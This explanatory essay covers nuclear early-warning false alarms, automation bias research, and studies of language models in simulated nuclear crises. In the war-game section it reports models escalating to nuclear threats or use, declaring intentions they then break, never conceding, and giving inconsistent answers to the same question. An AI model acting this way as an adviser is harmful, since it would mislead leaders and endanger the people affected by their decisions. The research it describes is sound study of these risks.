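That morning in June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles launched from submarines.

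The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD had no display that showed what it was sending.

Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the supposed attack differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was happening.

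Two days later, Brzezinski (1980) sent Brown a fact sheet that Carter had read. It credited the staff with acting "in accordance with established directives" and listed the cause as unknown. The next day, engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it, and bomber crews had to start their engines again.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false warnings had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had to approve every step towards a launch and many steps remained. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Bowsher, the head of the office, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that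 American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

These judgements are compatible if a premature reaction means sending up bombers rather than firing missiles. Bombers can turn back, but the Soviet Union might have seen them take off. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a Pentagon official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

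### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when computers at a bunker near Moscow reported one incoming American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, was supposed to pass warnings up the chain of command. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were terrible.

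Petrov decided that the warning was false. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so five made no sense, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground radars, which could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, still showed nothing several minutes later. Investigators found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

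Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the alarm, so it is unclear how far he broke the rules. If he reported it as false, he followed part of the procedure and added his own conclusion. His commander praised him at first. Petrov said he also received a reprimand for failing to keep the duty log, and that he never got a promised reward because it would have embarrassed the people responsible for the satellites.

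Petrov may not have prevented a war. The warning would still have had to convince his superiors and then the country's leaders. If Khromov's notes on Soviet procedure are accurate, those leaders would have prepared a response but waited for explosions before ordering it. Korobushin's account of a force ready to launch within minutes makes Petrov's decision look much more important. In either case, he stopped a false report near the bottom of the chain of command, before frightened leaders had to deal with it.

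On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper on accidental nuclear war, that it apparently looked like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. They reported the rocket, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was not heading for Russia.

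Barrett suggests that a single rocket worried the Russians because one warhead exploding high above the country could disable electronics before a larger strike. Petrov's reasoning, that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, would not have ruled this out. Russia has not published an account of the incident as detailed as the American reports, so it is hard to know how seriously Yeltsin or his advisers took the warning, and some of the alarm may have been for show.

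Separate sensors would also have been less useful in 1995, because there was a real rocket. A similar American alarm in March 1980 began when the Soviet Union test-fired missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The possible landing area of one missile included Alaska and part of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that it took five minutes to establish that the missiles had landed in the Soviet Union. In such cases the sensors are right, and officers have to work out where the missile is going and why somebody fired it.

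### Sagan's two theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan used incidents like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare two theories about dangerous technology. One came from researchers who had studied organisations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that an organisation can become highly reliable if its leaders put safety first, provide backups for equipment and people, train staff thoroughly and learn from mistakes.

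The other theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These "normal accidents", as Perrow called them, happen where parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads faster than anyone can intervene. Adding a backup may not help, since it makes the system more complicated and can itself fail in new ways. Sagan thought the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better than he had expected.

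Both sides can find support in the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Backups worked as the reliability theorists would predict, because direct lines from the sensors let officers check NORAD's data within a minute. The military also learned from the alarms. It spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software, so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the live computers. NORAD gave its line checks a different format from attack warnings and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers.

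But three of the alarms, those of 9 November 1979 and 3 and 6 June 1980, grew out of efforts to make the system more reliable. The November simulation was part of a test. The chip caused the first June alarm by corrupting a message meant to show that the lines were working, and the second came from the search for the cause of the first. This is close to what Perrow predicted, since no engineer studying the chip alone would have guessed that its failure could send bomber crews to their planes.

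The record of learning from failures is mixed too. Brown assured Carter in November 1979 that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated". That may have been true of incidents involving test data, but seven months later a different part failed. NORAD officials thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that false warnings had not stopped, and that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts could still produce different assessments from the same data. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences.

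Sagan argued that defence officials preferred blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual to admitting that the organisation had designed the system badly. Some insiders had similar worries at the time. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of "complacency" about false alerts. In June 1980, Odom told Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone", and asked for an outside commission.

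The alarms also show that following procedure did not always make things safer. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers followed rules that required them to check one source against another, and this worked well. But the bomber crews were also following rules when they started their engines in response to a corrupted message. In October 1979 the rule required a wider alarm, and the duty officer did better by ignoring it. Petrov probably did the same. Both men had noticed something the rule writers had not allowed for, though an officer who ignores a rule may also be wrong.

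Hart and Goldwater also saw the opposite danger, and asked whether the staff would have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Officers who have seen many false alarms learn to doubt the screens, which makes a mistaken launch less likely ("never") but a response to a real attack less certain ("always").

### What a record without nuclear war can prove

In each alarm described here, at least one safeguard failed and another worked. This supports the claim that militaries keep several layers of protection and that the layers are useful. It does not show that the risk is low, because there are few alarms and no nuclear wars to judge from.

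The table shows how likely the world would have been to avoid nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949, if the risk had been the same every year.

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 4% | 4% |

An annual risk of nuclear war as high as 4 per cent looks unlikely. But the record is only about twice as probable if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as it is if the risk is 1 per cent, so it is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Over the next century, an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would mean about a 1 in 10 chance of nuclear war, while 1 per cent would mean a chance of nearly 2 in 3.

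The absence of nuclear war would also be very weak evidence of low risk if such a war would have killed everyone who could later study it, because any historian would then find a record without one, however high the risk had been. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors to record them, so the peaceful record is still some evidence of low risk, though how much is disputed.

False alarms that stopped early are better evidence, since they leave witnesses in either case. They suggest that American safeguards were good at catching a single fault in peacetime, usually within five to eight minutes. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described another alarm that lasted seven minutes and was caused by a computer error at a radar station. These times are reassuring for a missile from Russia, which takes half an hour to arrive, but much less so for one from a submarine near the coast, which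 could land before the president had time to think after an eight-minute check.

A crisis would put more strain on the same safeguards. In Barrett's model of an accidental launch in peacetime, a fairly serious false alarm occurs, officers raise it to the highest level, and leaders choose to fire. In a crisis, minor alarms matter too if officers cannot explain them before leaders feel they must use their weapons or lose them. Leaders may also be more willing to believe that an attack is real. Sagan similarly argued that officers might have done more than start engines during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 if the Soviets had tested missiles at the wrong moment or if there had been a serious confrontation.

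The public record contains few examples from such conditions. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis but remained almost unknown for many years. Even the well-documented period has gaps. The public learned of another false alert, on 28 May 1980, only when the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, and the details of that alert are still classified. The Soviet record depends heavily on memories, and much less is known about false alarms in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

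After the June alarms, Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday produce another false alert, and said the country had to keep relying on "the human element" of the warning system. Odom urged Brzezinski to support a command system that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his own choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

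## How AI warnings and advice affect human judgement

The "human element" that Brown wanted the country to rely on worked in past false alarms because officers could check the warning against other sensors or against how they expected an attack to look. A reviewer adds protection only by knowing or noticing something that the warning doesn't reflect. AI could give reviewers better evidence, but it could also become the only source they consult.

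### What AI does in nuclear warning today

Most of the public information concerns the United States. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as a semi-automated system in which computers detect and track possible launches and operators decide what the tracks mean. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that the early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI.

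| Use of AI | Public status |
|---|---|
| Simple AI in early-warning sensors | In use |
| Software that judges from speed, shape and altitude whether an object is a missile, to reduce false tracks | Northrop Grumman was developing it for the US Space Force in 2024 |
| Software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and points out connections analysts might miss | The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 |
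| Tools that help nuclear commanders choose a response | Possible later, as confidence in AI grows |
| AI in the formal decision to use nuclear weapons | No evidence in September 2025 that any state intended it |

The last row is the judgement of Shanahan, a retired American general. He also saw no evidence that any state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That seems to conflict with the memo, because early-warning sensors are part of those systems. The disagreement is probably about what counts as AI, since automatic recognition of missile plumes goes back to the 1970s. General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it under human authority.

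Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or spot sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. The first technique might have exposed Petrov's false alarm, and the second might have caught the faulty chip of 1980. Neither would have resolved the Norwegian alarm of 1995, because the rocket was real. Agahi writes that software may be good at detecting a launch, but that judging whether the launch is a threat requires political and military context that the software may lack.

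### Why fewer false alarms may not mean fewer mistakes

Suppose that a real attack happens on 1 day in 100,000, which is about once in 274 years. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would share the important feature, which is that attacks are much rarer than errors. The chance that a given alarm is real is

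(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) = about 1 per cent.

The system is right almost every day, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to 1 day in 10,000, an officer who believed every alarm would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

The number of false alarms that reach the country's leaders also depends on the staff who screen them. Suppose the staff distrusted the old system, so they checked every alarm and passed on 1 per cent of the false ones. They trust the new system and pass on 20 per cent of its false alarms. The table also assumes that they pass on every real alarm.

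| System | False alarms a year | Share passed on | False alarms passed on a year | Chance that an alarm passed on is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.37 | 1% | 0.0037 | 50% |
| New, with equally careful staff | 0.037 | 1% | 0.00037 | 91% |
| New, at break-even | 0.037 | 10% | 0.0037 | 50% |
| New, with trusting staff | 0.037 | 20% | 0.0073 | 33% |

If staff trust the new software, false alarms reach the leaders twice as often as before, even though the software is ten times better. The new system is safer overall only if staff pass on fewer than 10 per cent of its false alarms. If they stay as careful as they were, it is ten times safer.

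A pass rate of 1 per cent is close to that of American officers. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they discussed 147 possible threats and passed four of them, or about 3 per cent, to the next level.

Some extra trust in the new system would be reasonable, because its alarms are nine times as likely to be real. But if that trust led staff to pass on nine times the share of false alarms, they would lose nearly all of the improvement. They would also have little chance to learn caution from experience. The old system produces a false alarm about every three years and the new one about every 27, so most officers would finish their careers without seeing a false alarm from the new system.

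The pass rate could also rise for a reason unrelated to trust. Officers reject false alarms largely by checking a second sensor. If the software has already combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, they may have no independent data left to check.

### Whether people trust machines too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the system misidentified friendly aircraft and crews were used to leaving it on automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's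 computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, describes the largest experiment on the question in a military setting. (Lauren Kahn, who worked on both papers, is not Herman Kahn, who wrote about the doomsday machine.) Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look.

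After participants answered, most received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers also said that the adviser's extensive testing and training was either complete or still in progress. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

How often people changed their answer on an AI's advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence caused by a little knowledge. The differences are small, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the top of the scale is based on few real experts. Changing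 an answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

Kahn and Horowitz later ran the same test with Laura Resnick Samotin on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good changes from bad ones. For this they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

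| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all trials analysed) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice (share of all trials analysed) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, though some people may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference between the groups, but they could not prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice with only two possible answers, about the same as guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

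Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers said that the adviser was well tested, and 4.6 per cent when they said that testing was unfinished. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, but the result is less reassuring for nuclear warning. The advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to what they were told about the adviser's reliability rather than to its actual reliability. The staff in the invented example do the same when they start to pass on more alarms.

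Serving personnel seem even more sceptical. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a system the military uses to recommend targets. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when participants were given more detail about the evidence.

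In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) calls this a single study with clear limitations but points out that many lawyers and ethicists had assumed automation bias without testing for it. The Australian Army Research Centre's simulation project, *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices*, also found that people may give an AI's information no weight at all.

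A reader of Schneier's blog contrasted the Israeli result with reports that officers in Gaza approved targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of such fast decisions were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the case points to a problem that experiments on individuals cannot detect, which is that a military can make its staff's personal scepticism irrelevant by ordering them to accept any result above a set level of confidence.

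These studies are good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends, but weaker evidence about nuclear warning. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An officer at a warning centre might see the software's assessment first and never form a separate opinion. Nobody in the experiments had worked for years with a system that was almost always right, and earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors from over-trusting automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The aircraft experiments also could not test whether people overlook a danger because the machine gives no warning.

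People can also be sceptical of an AI's answer and still check less. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but made less effort themselves when the AI was confident. In a warning centre, an operator who made less effort might not telephone the radar station.

Distrust of machines makes nuclear weapons safer when the software reports an attack that is not happening. But if the software correctly reports that a radar track is a satellite falling out of orbit, frightened officers who distrust it may raise the alarm anyway, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* overrode their computer.

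### The Soviet VRYAN model

A computer can also frighten leaders without ever reporting a missile. Around 1980 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model to estimate whether the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian words for such an attack. A panel of advisers to the American president described the model in a 1990 review, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, which the US government declassified in 2015.

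VRYAN drew on about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political information. It fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Soviet experts believed their country was safe from attack at a score of 60 or more and dangerously weak at 40. By 1984 the score was about 45.

The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing to attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings or unusual appeals for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow treated the reports as evidence and asked for more. Even accurate reports can mislead by omission, because a reader who is told about ten lit windows but not the thousand dark ones will think that the ministry works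 all night.

People chose VRYAN's items and weights, so it was not AI in the sense used here. It was not connected to any weapon, and Soviet leaders kept every decision about nuclear use. But it turned their experts' assumptions into a number that looked like a measurement and was close to the level those experts considered dangerous. It is unclear how much the leaders relied on it. They had other reasons to be afraid in the early 1980s, including the Pershing II missiles.

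Modern AI could process far more information than VRYAN and might also take dark windows into account, but it could not correct for reports that officers never sent. A system built to search for signs of attack may also find some in peacetime, because some windows are always lit in a large country.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can go further than VRYAN and recommend what to do. Researchers began testing them in military simulations before the current generation of models existed. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts that year in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the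 models could be more aggressive. Jacquelyn Schneider, who had run human crisis games on cyberattacks, worked on both studies.

In an experiment that made headlines in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

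Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from about 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Payne scored each option for severity but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Any nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had intended. The other side saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

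Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21, involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. He counted any game in which either side reached a severity of 450, the level for tactical use, or higher. But some of the options above 450 were threats, such as a "strategic nuclear threat" at 850 and a "final nuclear warning" at 950, so a weapon may have exploded in fewer than 20 games. King's College London, in its press release *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, said only that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios.

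| Model | Reached tactical use or higher | Reached strategic threat or higher | Reached full-scale nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini was erratic and was the only model to deliberately choose full-scale nuclear war. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. When the scenario set a time limit, it escalated to tactical nuclear use in every game.

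Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars were accidents. In one, it had chosen tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into a full-scale attack. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, used this result to mock the press coverage. Its headline was accurate, since two of the three full-scale wars were accidents, but it gave readers no information about the real world.

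No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats did not make opponents concede either. After a nuclear action, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 per cent of the time.

The rules probably explain part of this. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. The scoring gave no comparable weight to the consequences that make real leaders hesitate, such as the deaths of their own citizens. Payne also told the models what kind of leader to play, including one who was "unpredictable" and had a high tolerance for risk. A person playing to win under these rules might also have used nuclear weapons, but Payne did not run the game with people.

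The effect of deadlines is more relevant to nuclear warning, because a leader warned of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might have concluded that it was too cautious. But each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other details.

### Later tests with other models

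In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models written scenarios about real countries and asked them to pick a response from a short list. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or they could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

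Each model threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of these answers. Nearly all of these cases were threats. Every model chose to use the weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, published the same month, found the reverse. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, recommended a launch in nearly every condition. Three Claude models did so less often, and their decisions varied with the language of the prompt. In scenarios where their side was equal or stronger, they launched 52 times in 180 runs in English and 5 times in 180 runs in Japanese.

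All of these experiments included GPT-5.2, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached tactical use or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Reached tactical use or higher in every game |
| Touchent | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

A figure such as 95 per cent therefore describes a model's behaviour in a particular game, not a general willingness to start a nuclear war. The tests consistently show that the models' choices depend heavily on how the problem is set up, which would be a serious weakness in an adviser. The models tested are also no longer the most capable, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they used.

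A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An officer who asked such a question once would see one confident recommendation and would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite.

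The models' choices also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in strategy, since the models sometimes cited a country's actual policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But an American analyst who used a model to predict North Korea's actions might get an overly alarming forecast. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, so their results do not show whether 31 per cent is too high.

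A model that answers consistently is not necessarily safer. Of the eight models in the escalation scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

### Whether advice can steer a decision

The obvious objection to these simulations is that they give language models a role that no state gives them. Payne agrees, writing that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". He thinks the models are more useful for studying how crises develop, and RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI could help leaders see in advance where escalation tends to run out of control. On this view, a model that launches nuclear weapons too readily in a game is a flawed research tool but not a danger to anyone.

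The objection is right about who decides, but a model can affect a decision without making it. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter systems next to nuclear command, such as intelligence networks and conventional weapons. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and many others feed information into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports from a region, and the summary could go into a wider assessment that a general uses to brief the president. The general and the president may never learn that AI was involved. The false 2026 report about a Chinese ship travelled in much this way before somebody checked it.

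A model that drafts options could also influence a leader through which options it leaves out or repeats. If its options never include a concession, as in Payne's games, a president with seven minutes to choose from a prepared list may not think of one. Jensen and colleagues raise the concern that leaders may come to see nuclear threats as ordinary if a model often suggests them. Either effect could occur even if the president trusted the AI no more than a human adviser.

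No published experiment has tested whether AI advice changes what leaders do in a nuclear crisis. The aircraft studies show that advice can change quick judgements, and that military training may limit the damage when the advice is wrong. The nuclear simulations show that language models can give extreme or inconsistent advice, but they had no human decision-maker for the models to influence. Jensen and colleagues call for experiments that combine the two. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing systems with their operators when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure.

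Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help shape nuclear options. Disclosure would help a president who had time to ask questions. In a crisis too short for questions, having some evidence that AI had not processed would matter more. Otherwise, a president might believe that satellites, radars and intelligence reports had each confirmed an attack, when one program had interpreted all of them and made the same mistake each time.

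## What governments have promised about human control, and whether it can be checked

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have promised human control or endorsed the principle, and the Arms Control Association describes "a broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop. The promises sound alike but cover different steps between the sensor and the launch, and only some would apply to a program that interprets all the evidence before the president sees it.

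### What each promise covers

| Who and when | Wording | Step it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Important steps before and after the decision |
| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
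| Pakistan, reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| China, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility", with "all relevant weapons systems" under human control | The weapons |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps not only about use |
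| US, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Steps before and after the decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" | Unclear |

The differences matter if, for example, software combines satellite and radar data and rates an attack as almost certain. Suppose the president sees only that rating and orders a launch. The launch would be consistent with the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping because a person made the decision, and with the principle in section 1638 because crews turned their keys. Only a promise about "informing" the decision could rule it out, and only if rating the warning was a critical action in which no person took part.

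It is also unclear what taking part means. The three governments behind the 2022 paper presumably meant that there must be a person somewhere between the sensor and the president, so an officer who glanced at the software's rating and passed it on might be enough. They cannot have meant that people must do all the important work, because American satellites have recognised missile plumes automatically since the 1970s.

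The 2026 American promise, made in a report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, may be slightly looser than the Biden administration's. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration dropped that phrase and added "in all cases". Read literally, the new wording requires a person somewhere in the process rather than at every critical step, though the drafters may not have intended any change. Both versions cover decisions to start and end nuclear use but don't mention the choices in between, many of which McGuire expected AI might make.

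None of the wording in the table specifies when a person has to decide. A president who put Lowther and McGiffin's system in automatic mode could argue that a human controlled the decision by choosing the responses in advance, and that the crews who turned their keys carried it out. A Russian leader who switched on a fully automatic version of Perimeter could claim to have played "a decisive role". Several of these promises would therefore arguably allow a doomsday device.

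American commanders already use AI for the work that leads up to a decision. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, which published the paper, quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse and interpret "vast data streams". Britain also allowed for such uses in its 2022 defence AI strategy, which promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

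### Disagreement about the terms

Countries that use the same words may mean different things. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that one government may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop. Definitions of "nuclear command, control and communications" also vary. In China it refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and monitoring events. A ban on AI in "nuclear command" would therefore cover more in the United States than in China.

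Russia has objected to more precise language. In December 2024 it told the UN that it regarded human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint", but it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The terms are vague, but without them or something more exact, it is hard to say what would break Russia's promise.

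The Arms Control Association lists no promise of human control from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and a promise about who controls them would be an admission that it has them. North Korea's 2022 law on "automatic" retaliation suggests a move away from human control, even if the retaliation probably relies on officers rather than a machine.

### How easily a government could change its mind

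A government can withdraw most of these promises as easily as it made them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement by Biden and Xi was not a formal agreement. Section 1638 is harder to remove, because only Congress can repeal a statute. But the section declares a policy and uses "should not" where a prohibition would normally use "shall not".

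The American record since 2022 is mixed. The United States kept its policy of having a human in the loop after Trump succeeded Biden, but it stopped supporting a broader UN resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for such a resolution in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, when it objected to "creating a global governance regime". The 2025 resolution still passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also opposed.

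### The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly also adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which is not legally binding, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that contain AI. It urged nuclear-armed countries to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to tell other countries, voluntarily and without harming their security, how they carry out those policies.

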